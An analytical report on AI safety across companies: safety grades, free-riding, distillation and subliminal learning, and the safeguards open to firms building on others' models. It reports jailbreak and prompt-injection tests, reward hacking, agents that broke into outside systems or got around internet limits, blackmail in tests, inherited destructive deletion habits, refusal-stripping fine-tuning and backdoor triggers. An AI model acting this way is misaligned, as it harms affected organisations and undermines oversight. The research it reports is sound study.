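Comparing each company with itself over time is a better test than a single ranking, because a company's nationality and founders usually stay the same. Between the institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The next table shows how far each company's best public model was behind the best one available, on Epoch AI's scores, and how the company's safety grade changed. Mistral is missing because the earlier edition did not cover it.

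| Company | Points behind on 1 December 2025 | Points behind on 3 June 2026 | Safety grade |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 4.0 | C+ both times |
| OpenAI | 2.8 | 0 | C+ to C |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 7.1 | C both times |
| Alibaba | 8.3 | 8.2 | D- both times |
| Meta | 20.0 | 9.2 | D to D+ |
| xAI | 6.2 | 9.6 | D to F |
| Z.ai | 11.8 | 10.9 | D to D- |
| DeepSeek | 6.6 | 12.5 | D to F |

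Among the followers, the biggest changes fit the idea that safety practices improve as a company catches up and worsen as it falls behind. Meta narrowed its capability gap by 11 points and its safety grade improved, while xAI and DeepSeek fell further behind and their grades dropped to F. Alibaba's gap and grade stayed the same. The leaders don't fit this pattern. OpenAI took first place in capability but its safety grade fell, while Google lost first place and kept the same grade.

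Meta's case suggests how catching up could improve safety practices. Its previous best public model, Llama 4 Maverick, was far behind the frontier. Muse Spark was capable enough to reach a danger threshold in Meta's framework, so the company had to add safeguards before releasing it. But Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and reviewers afterwards noticed a change in attitude to the risks of advanced AI. The new leaders may have improved both the models and the safety work.

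xAI's fall is partly due to how the institute measured safety. The company did not answer the survey, though it had for earlier editions. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and on military use. xAI got an F in that domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. Other criticisms were about its precautions. It had no test results on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure for deciding what to do if a model crossed a danger threshold.

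Grok 4.6, released in August, brought xAI back to within about six points of the best public model on Epoch AI's list. If being closer to the frontier improves a company's safety practices, xAI's next safety grade should rise.

### What happens when outsiders test the models?

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what firms disclose. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When it used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

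CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI has a stake in the result. Its job includes assessing what the US government calls adversary AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". American developers may also have trained their models to resist a jailbreak that was already well known. That would make the test a slightly unfair measure of resistance to new attacks, but fixing known weaknesses is one of the safety practices in question. The gap between 8% and 94% is too large for the choice of test alone to explain.

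It is not clear whether DeepSeek has improved since. CAISI (2026) tested the company's V4 Pro model in April and published results on capability and cost, but none on safeguards. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months, because they left out several tests on which the model did badly. Since a company's own results can overstate its model's capability, its claims about the model's safety need checking too.

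Newer evidence covers more companies. In December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 tests of how models behave, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures how often attackers can take control of a model with hidden instructions, within 15 attempts. Some of the results were:

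| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Hijacked by hidden instructions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | – | 94.3% |

On the whole, models from trailing companies behaved worse. The seven models that reward-hacked least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But Google had the model most resistant to hijacking and also one, Gemini 3.8 Flash from its cheaper line, that cheated more often than xAI's. Because a leading company's models can differ this much, tests of a particular model are a better guide for a company choosing one than its developer's overall grade.

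### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

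Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. One of the world's most capable AI developers was therefore unaware of its models' role for about a week after the attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Models tested by or for Google and Meta also reached outside systems without authorisation that year.

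The incidents delayed the leaders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on its largest planned training run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused further training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

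Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, although Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. These are dangers to the firm, so in this respect it was safer to be behind in 2026.

The break-ins also show a weakness in the safety grades. Anthropic's began in April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the company disclosed them eight weeks after the cut-off, so reviewers gave it the highest score without knowing about them. The institute had, however, criticised the industry for paying too little attention to what models do inside a company before release. It noted that outsiders finished testing an OpenAI model only after staff had used it widely.

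Accidents at leading companies do not show that leaders are simply more careless. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills cannot have an accident during such a test, but it also won't learn how dangerous those models are. A company with poor monitoring may have accidents it never notices. Followers have had similar problems. Reviewers noted that an Alibaba AI agent had acted without permission, and thought the company had dealt with the incident properly.

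### Better precautions, bigger hazards

A company can be more careful than its rivals and still put the world at greater risk, because its models can do more damage when precautions fail. In a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 6.3% of runs, and that the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Both models came from the same developer and ran without the filters, so the difference lay in the models.

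CAISI's jailbreak results give a rough idea of how far better precautions can make up for a bigger hazard. If a follower's model complies with 94% of malicious requests and the leader's complies with 8%, and both receive the same requests, the follower's is more dangerous as long as the leader's does less than about 12 times as much harm each time it complies (94/8). The follower's model could easily be more dangerous if the gap in capability is small, but the leader's would be more dangerous, despite its precautions, if it could do something catastrophic that no other model could.

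CAISI estimates that DeepSeek reaches a given level of capability about eight months after the leaders. Unless DeepSeek's safeguards improve in that time, a capability that the leaders had guarded fairly well then becomes available with much weaker protection, although defenders will have had those months to prepare.

New oversight has so far focused on the companies with the biggest hazards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI also says it is allowing some form of the embedded evaluators it had promised, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Both steps could fill a gap, since almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests when the institute graded them. But if they apply only to the leaders, they won't improve the weaker safeguards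 on the models that followers release a few months later.

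## Do firms behind the frontier free-ride on the leaders' safety work?

Followers could offset some of their weaker safety practices by using the leaders' work. They can read the leaders' papers and run their safety tests, and a firm that buys access to a leader's model also gets many of its safeguards. Borrowing this work saves followers money, but it makes the world safer only if the work still protects people when a follower uses it, and if leaders keep producing it when their rivals pay nothing for it.

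A firm free-rides only if it contributes less than its share, for example if it relies on the leaders' safety methods and has the resources to add to them but chooses not to. Learning from a rival's published paper is not free-riding in itself. Researchers publish so that others will use their results, one firm's use of a method doesn't stop others from using it, and the firm may publish something useful in return.

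Even then, nobody has agreed on what a firm's share of safety work should be. If it depends on revenue, Alibaba owes far more than Z.ai. If it depends on how dangerous a firm's models are, the three leaders owe the most, and a small follower that contributes nothing may owe little.

### Why firms do too little

Suppose that a safety method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of four firms, and that all four can use it once it exists. It is worth 16 in total, so the firms would gain 6 between them. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose 6. If several firms split the cost equally, the results are:

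| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each firm that pays | Net gain to each firm that does not |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | – |

One firm can refuse to pay and still get the method, because the other three come out slightly ahead even if they pay for it themselves. If two refuse, the remaining two would lose money by paying for it, so the method doesn't get made. Every firm would like to be the one that refuses, so all four may go without a method that would benefit them all.

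*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this reasoning to training data that make models safer. Collecting such data takes time and plausibly makes a developer less competitive, so each developer has a reason to leave it to others. The problem would be smaller if customers preferred safer products, but the paper leaves open how much they do.

Firms are especially likely to underfund safety research with uncertain results, because they pay upfront and much of the benefit goes to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments could require AI developers to join a mutual insurer, which its customers own. The insurer would have a reason to fund safety research, and every member would pay towards it.

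Even if firms cooperated, they would still have no reason to count the public's benefit from safety work. Suppose that another method costs 20 and is worth 4 to each of four firms and 30 to everyone else. It is worth 46 in all, but the firms together would pay at most 16, so they would not fund it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

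A leader may sometimes fund safety work that benefits every firm. If the first method were worth 12 to the leader, it would develop the method alone and gain 2. This is plausible for hazards that leaders encounter first. OpenAI and Anthropic lost weeks of training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so better ways to contain agents were probably worth more to them than to a follower.

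### The best effort and the weakest effort

Free-riding does more harm to some kinds of safety work than to others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished shared goods that depend on the best contributor from those that depend on the worst. A published safety method is close to the first kind, since everyone can use the best one. But criminals can use whichever model has the weakest protection, so keeping a dangerous capability from them is close to the second kind.

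Suppose that three firms have the same dangerous capability and put efforts of 8, 3 and 1 into safety:

| Efforts | Quality of the best published method | Protection against misuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8, 3 and 1 | 8 | 1 |
| The top firm does more: 10, 3 and 1 | 10 | 1 |
| The bottom firm does more: 8, 3 and 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the top firm does anything: 8, 0 and 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the work is a published method, the firms with efforts of 3 and 1 add nothing and might as well stop and use the leader's method. But protection against misuse depends only on the firm that makes the least effort, so the leader's extra effort is wasted.

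Protection depends only on the firms that already have the capability, so it changes as followers catch up. If the leader reaches the capability in January, the next firm in April and the last in September, the protection is 8 until April, 3 until September and 1 from then on. Unless the followers improve, the leader's effort gives everyone else only three months of strong protection in which to prepare, for example by fixing the software that criminals would attack.

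Most safety work falls between these extremes. Two teams that test the same model may find different flaws, so a second team can catch some that the first missed, even if it is less skilled.

### Which safeguards reach other firms?

A follower that trains its own models can copy what leaders publish but gets none of the protection built into the leaders' products. A firm that builds on another developer's model gets much more protection, as long as its requests go through the developer's servers.

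| Safety work | Firm that trains its own model | Firm that buys access through an API | Firm that downloads an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods, tests and tools | Can use them | Can use them | Can use them |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Must do its own | Included | Included, but removable |
| Filters on requests and answers | Must build its own | Usually included | Must add its own |
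| Monitoring for misuse | Must do its own | The developer does some | Must do its own |
| Security of the model's weights | Must do its own | The developer does it | Impossible, since the weights are public |

The filters matter a great deal for the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra. In simulations with its filters switched off, Astra carried out attacks that no one had asked for. A follower that distilled Astra's abilities into its own model would not get those filters.

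Even published safety work costs money to use. A company can read how Anthropic tests for biological risk, but it still has to pay biologists to test its own model.

### What survives fine-tuning

A downstream firm that customises a model can lose the model's safeguards, and some people remove them on purpose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, who fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and one Mistral model on harmful examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The original models refused all the unsafe instructions, and the altered ones refused about 1%.

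Firms can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned small Llama 2 and Mistral models on school mathematics, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on computer code. Training on this harmless material made it easier for attackers to get dangerous answers, and mixing in some harmful examples increased the damage. Earlier work found that harmless examples did the most damage when they contained lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which are common in business documents.

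A firm that fine-tunes a model therefore has to test its safety again, even if the original developer already did. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library meant to help these firms measure and repair such damage. The licence allows free use for research and audits but prohibits commercial exploitation, so some companies would have to pay. It is also unknown whether the repairs last if the firm keeps fine-tuning.

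### What passes through distillation

Distillation can pass on safe behaviour, because a student model can learn from a teacher's refusals and the reasoning behind them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared students of different teachers. The students' safety varied with the teacher, but a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. Weak teachers also did more damage to students' other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 48–57% of its general usefulness after learning from a teacher about a tenth of its size.

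Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach. In an experiment first published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal and then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite far more often, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

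van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians, actors and chess moves. Each student learned from 10,000 answers by a teacher of the same model. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers. A control student, whose teacher had no such preference, did so in about 0.06%.

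The effect was weaker with chess moves than with numbers, and a Mistral model showed almost none. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teacher models that favored them.

### An agent that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect with a dangerous habit instead of a harmless favourite animal. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student agent on the rest. The teacher and student both started as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

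They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could delete or handle in a milder way. Averaged over three training runs, its first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely between the runs, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

The teacher's habit explains only part of this, because students of a teacher trained on reversible actions, in the same format, also chose destruction 6.9% of the time. The short plans had apparently taught them to act at once instead of investigating. A second test therefore let agents investigate a problem first, then carried out their decisions. The biased students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

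A second AI model checked 1,200 filtered plans and found one that hinted at deletion, but removing it did not reduce the effect. The filter had removed 39–84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers', so the effect may have persisted because the selection of remaining tasks itself carried information. Dang and colleagues could not establish how the habit was passed on.

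A teacher model can also pass caution on to its students. When a teacher was trained to prefer reversible actions, its students chose such actions in 82.7% of the tasks where deletion was correct, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This caution made the students worse at the job. They may have learned it through ordinary imitation, since the filter removed only destructive actions.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a comparable result for cheating. Student models trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model that cheated at a game tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed seven traits through successive generations of models. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare cases where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

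### Would a follower inherit a leader's traits?

In most of these experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model. A follower that distils a leader's outputs starts from a different model because it does not have the leader's weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much this difference matters, using small open research models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. It counted a student as affected if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

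| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

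Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger Qwen and OLMo models. After an OLMo student learned from a Qwen teacher with a preference for tigers, the rate at which it named tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The deletion habit in Dang and colleagues' study did pass from Llama to Qwen on average, raising the rate of destructive choices from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of the three training runs the rate fell to 3.6%.

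Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen student model whose teacher favored wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when given none. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect while training all the weights, though in a model about a fortieth of the size.

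A follower that copies a leader should therefore expect to get mainly what is visible in the leader's answers. It won't reliably inherit the leader's good habits unless it deliberately trains on them, and it probably won't inherit many hidden bad ones. The danger is greater for a firm that makes training data with the same open-weight model it then fine-tunes. It needs to test how the finished model behaves, because reading the data may not reveal the problem.

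### Why leaders keep some research to themselves

Followers can copy only what leaders publish, and leaders hold some safety research back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. That July Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that much of its safety work was unpublished. A senior researcher at Anthropic said that staff there are generally free to publish, but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

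Most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for lack of time. Researchers have to write up and defend each result, and many results are too small to be worth the effort. Some work is dangerous to share. A description of a new jailbreak, for example, helps attackers until developers fix the weakness. Other research would help rivals build more capable models. For instance, methods for supervising an AI on tasks that people cannot easily check can also make it better at those tasks.

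Leaders also have commercial reasons for secrecy. When Anthropic published tests in which Claude blackmailed people, the company got hostile press coverage for a problem that other developers' models shared. A safety method can be a selling point as well. According to a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, makers of self-driving cars hold back crash data partly because they treat knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

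Secrecy can lead a firm to do work it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, a firm that paid 10 for a method worth 4 to it would lose 6. If keeping the method secret also won it customers worth 7, it would gain 1 and so do the work. But its three rivals would go without a method worth 4 to each, and some might pay to invent it again.

This motive is weaker for work on preventing catastrophes. A business will pay for a model that does not delete its files, but it has little reason to pay a particular supplier to reduce the risk of a global disaster, because it gets the same protection whichever supplier it uses. Firms therefore lose fewer sales by sharing research on catastrophic risk, but they also earn less by doing it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that leading developers should do such research together, so that competition does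 not lead them to neglect safety.

Unpublished findings still spread as employees talk and change jobs. A former OpenAI researcher said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This helps companies whose staff live near one another, so followers in China or Europe probably learn less this way than those in San Francisco.

### Can sharing safety research do harm?

Some people worry that better safety research could make the world less safe if only careful firms act on it. The argument has four steps:

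1. Firms with better models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use the models in their own research.
2. Safety work slows a firm down.
3. Careless firms are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful firms adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

Each new safeguard would then slow the careful firms but not the careless ones, until a careless firm took the lead. Suppose a careful leader is four months ahead of its follower, and both produce a new generation of models every six months. If only the leader adds a month of testing to each generation, the follower catches up after 28 months.

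The second step is the weakest, because some safety work makes products better. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, so even careless firms had a strong reason to adopt it. The argument applies only to safeguards that cost more than they earn.

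Careful firms had not fallen behind by mid-2026, either. The three companies with the most capable models also had the three highest safety scores from the Future of Life Institute. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but it does not prove that safety work never holds a firm back, because these three may simply have been rich enough to afford both safety work and capable models.

Withholding safety research has its own dangers. A careful firm that does not know about a hazard may cause a disaster, and one that does know may lose time inventing a safeguard it could have copied. Governments also find it hard to require a test that nobody has developed. People who make the argument generally conclude that governance work deserves more money, not that researchers should stop publishing.

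Economic models give the worry some support, because they show that helping the more careful firm can reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a government that subsidises one AI developer's computing power. Helping a much more careful developer often improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful can often reduce it. In many cases the government does better to help the less careful developer, because a careful rival will not cut its precautions as much to keep up. The comparison is loose, since a subsidy for computing power differs from a free safety method.

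In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI, because each expects the other to race. Better research alone may therefore fail to produce a safe pace of development. This supports the case for regulation, but it does not imply that the research does harm.

### What followers give back

Followers contribute to safety research mainly through their open-weight models. To study how a model works inside, researchers need to examine and change its internal calculations, which developers of closed models do not normally allow. Nief and colleagues, for example, switched their trained add-on off and on at individual words, and found that most of the subliminal effect remained when the add-on was active only at the word "Qwen" in the opening instructions.

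Research on subliminal learning shows how much outside researchers depend on models from firms such as Alibaba, Mistral and Google. Van der Weijden and colleagues used models from these three firms because they could not repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had used was no longer available. Alibaba got a D- from the Future of Life Institute, but outside researchers have learned a good deal from its Qwen models about how distillation can go wrong.

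Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's Llama to develop tools for testing, defending or understanding models. They say several of these tools later worked on closed models. They were arguing for more open releases, so they had a reason to present Llama favourably.

The same releases weaken protection against misuse, since anyone can download a model and remove its refusals. In terms of the earlier example, an open-weight release can improve the best safety method while lowering the weakest protection. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the model is. An 8-billion-parameter model that helps researchers understand distillation poses little danger, unlike one that can write attacks on web browsers.

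Followers give back much less through testing. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that several of them test even their own models for chemical or biological risks. Most of the best-known independent tests come from organisations that do not sell general-purpose models, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Their work can make up for some of the testing that followers don't do.

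The charge of free-riding is largely fair for testing, but not for research on how models work. Companies usually release open-weight models to win users rather than to give something back to the leaders, but researchers still benefit from them.

### Does safety research need a frontier model?

If useful safety research required the best models, firms behind the frontier could contribute little and would have a good excuse. Anthropic defends its own position with a similar claim, that it would lose its ability to do such research if it fell behind. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Critics reply that companies can use such claims as an excuse to keep building more powerful AI.

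In 2026 an analyst tested the claim on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety, published between 2019 and 2025 and listed in three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how much each one's main result depended on advanced models:

- 1: the result needed no experiments on AI models, as with a mathematical proof.
- 2: models behind the frontier were enough.
- 3: stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones could also show the main result.
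- 4: only a frontier model could have produced the result.

Using a frontier model was not enough for a paper to score 4. One study of AI agents that blackmail people included leading models but scored 3, because DeepSeek's R1 also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. A paper on training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules scored 4, because the method depended on abilities that only a frontier model had at the time.

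The model could score 477 of the contributions:

| Group | Frontier model unnecessary (1 or 2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Frontier model necessary (4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most-cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Work involving a frontier AI company | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Work from other known organisations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Only 13 contributions needed a frontier model. The most influential work relied on strong models more often, but few of its results required one. The share of contributions that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

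The need for a frontier model varies by subject. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Of the papers on evaluations, 62.5% scored 3. Papers on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest share that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%. That makes sense, because researchers can't learn much about containing a model that tries to escape by studying one too weak to try.

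### How far to trust the result

An AI model did the scoring, and the analyst checked only ten of its scores by hand. Five matched exactly and the others were off by one, mostly with the model giving a 3 and the analyst a 2. None of the disagreements involved a 4. On a sample of 100 papers, only 5% scored in the top category even when the instructions favoured the companies' claim. It is therefore fairly certain that few papers needed a frontier model, but less certain what share benefited from stronger models.

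A more serious problem is that researchers choose questions they can answer. Most of them cannot alter or look inside a frontier model, so they do research that does not require it. Companies may also keep private the work that depends most on frontier models. Published papers show that much useful research is possible without the best models, but not how much more people would learn with them.

It also provides little evidence about timing. If a dangerous behaviour first appears in an unreleased model, only its developer can study it until other firms catch up. A firm four to six months behind could do most of the research in the sample, but it would often learn about new dangers after the leader encountered them.

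This weakens the argument that a careful company must lead to do safety research, though the company may still need to lead for other reasons, such as discovering new hazards early. Open-weight models were useful even to people who also had access to closed ones. Of the 330 papers whose models the analyst could classify, 64.2% used both kinds, 25.8% used only open-weight models, and 10% used only closed ones.

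### Small public versions of frontier models

Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose a way for outsiders to study models more like the leaders' own. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to publish an "analog" of it, with 0.5–5% as many parameters, within one to three months. The company would train the analog on the same data and distil the larger model into it. Anyone could then examine the analog, and the company could apply the findings to the full model.

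An 8-billion-parameter analog would cost an estimated $92,759, including $70,053 for initial training. That is about 0.1% of the assumed cost of a frontier model, or 0.2% if staff costs double the total. In the earlier example, a firm would not pay 10 for a method worth 4 to it. The rule would make the leaders pay a small amount so that universities and other companies could do more of the research.

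The proposal depends on whether safety methods that work on a small model also work on a much larger one. In one experiment, researchers trained several models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger, and the models did so almost every time. The researchers then found an adjustment to the internal calculations of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that disabled the trigger. When they converted the adjustment for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, adjustments from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

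These results are promising, but the larger models had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, whereas a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier model might also behave in ways the analog never does.

If safety methods carry over from the analog to the full model, some attacks may too, so criminals could practise on the public analog. The proposal would require companies to check whether attacks carry over before release, and would allow them up to three months to do so. A company that found a serious weakness would then have to fix the full model before the deadline or publish the analog knowing that it could help attackers.

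## What can a firm control when it builds on another company's model?

A firm that builds on a leader's model gets many of the leader's safeguards and any flaws in the model. It can't change how the leader trained the model and can rarely inspect its inner workings. It does control the product around the model, including which systems the model can reach and who checks its work. These controls mainly protect the firm and its customers, and do less for everyone else, because some dangers come from the model itself.

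One example is a firm that sells a coding agent, an AI system that works on a customer's software with little supervision. The firm buys access to the model through an API. The agent reads the customer's code, edits files, runs tests and then proposes its changes to a programmer.

### From choosing a model to handling an accident

The firm makes decisions at eight layers of this product, and at almost every one the supplier decides something too:

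| Layer | What the firm controls | What only the supplier controls | What neither can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Which model and version to buy, and how to test it | Training, and how long a version stays available | That the model has no hidden flaws |
| Instructions | The standing instructions that go with every request | How the supplier trains the model to treat them | That the model will always follow them |
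| Tools and permissions | Which files, commands and websites the agent can use | Tools that run on the supplier's servers | That the barriers have no gaps |
| Filters | Its own checks on requests and answers | The filters built into the service | How much harmful material gets past both |
| Logging | Records of what the agent received, wrote and did | Its own records, and how much of the model's reasoning customers see | That the written reasoning shows why the model acted |
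| Human review | Which actions need approval, and whose | Nothing in the firm's product | That reviewers notice subtle faults |
| Staged rollout | How many customers get a new version, and when | Changes to the model behind the API | That rare faults will appear during the trial |
| Incident response | Stopping the agent, undoing its work and telling customers | Correcting the model and warning other customers | That the correction removed the cause |

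Before it buys, the firm can try several models on its own coding tasks, and it will learn more from this than from a public ranking. Such tests usually catch common faults but miss most rare ones. If a fault appears once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of showing it. If the fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, the same trial will miss it 97% of the time. The supplier can test more and knows what went into the training, but it can't prove that a fault is absent either.

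The firm can instruct the agent never to access the customer's live database, but the model may misinterpret the instruction or follow a conflicting one that an attacker has hidden in a file. Permissions are more dependable because ordinary software enforces them, so an agent without access to the database can't delete it, whatever the model outputs. The firm can also have the agent work on a copy of the code, in an environment that connects only to approved sites. Such barriers sometimes fail. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet restrictions.

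Filters can block some harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow. The supplier filters for misuse, such as requests for malware. It sees requests from many customers, so it may recognise an attack that would look harmless to any one of them. The firm can add its own filters to keep passwords out of the agent's output, and can later use logs to reconstruct what happened.

Human review catches many of the remaining mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes a week and 20 contain a serious bug. If automated tests catch half of those and reviewers catch 80% of the rest, two get through. In practice the number would probably be higher, because bugs that get past the tests tend to be harder for people to spot.

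When a new version of the model arrives, the firm can give it 1% of the work before using it for everything. For an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day, that is 100 tasks. A version that fails badly on average once in 200 tasks has a 39% chance of failing at least once on the first day and a 99% chance within ten days. If it fails, the firm can stop the agent, cancel its passwords and restore the customer's files, but it has to wait for the supplier to correct the model.

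### Failures that get past permissions and review

How well these layers work depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Permissions | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the live database | Stop it, if the agent has no access | Stops it, if deletion needs approval |
| Hidden instructions tell the agent to send out passwords | Stop it, if the agent can't reach the passwords or the attacker's site | May come too late |
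| The agent writes an ordinary bug | Don't help, since writing code is its job | Catches many |
| A flaw from training makes the agent write insecure code in rare situations | Don't help | Catches it only if the reviewer recognises the weakness |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Limit the damage, but don't reveal the change | May notice that the work has got worse |
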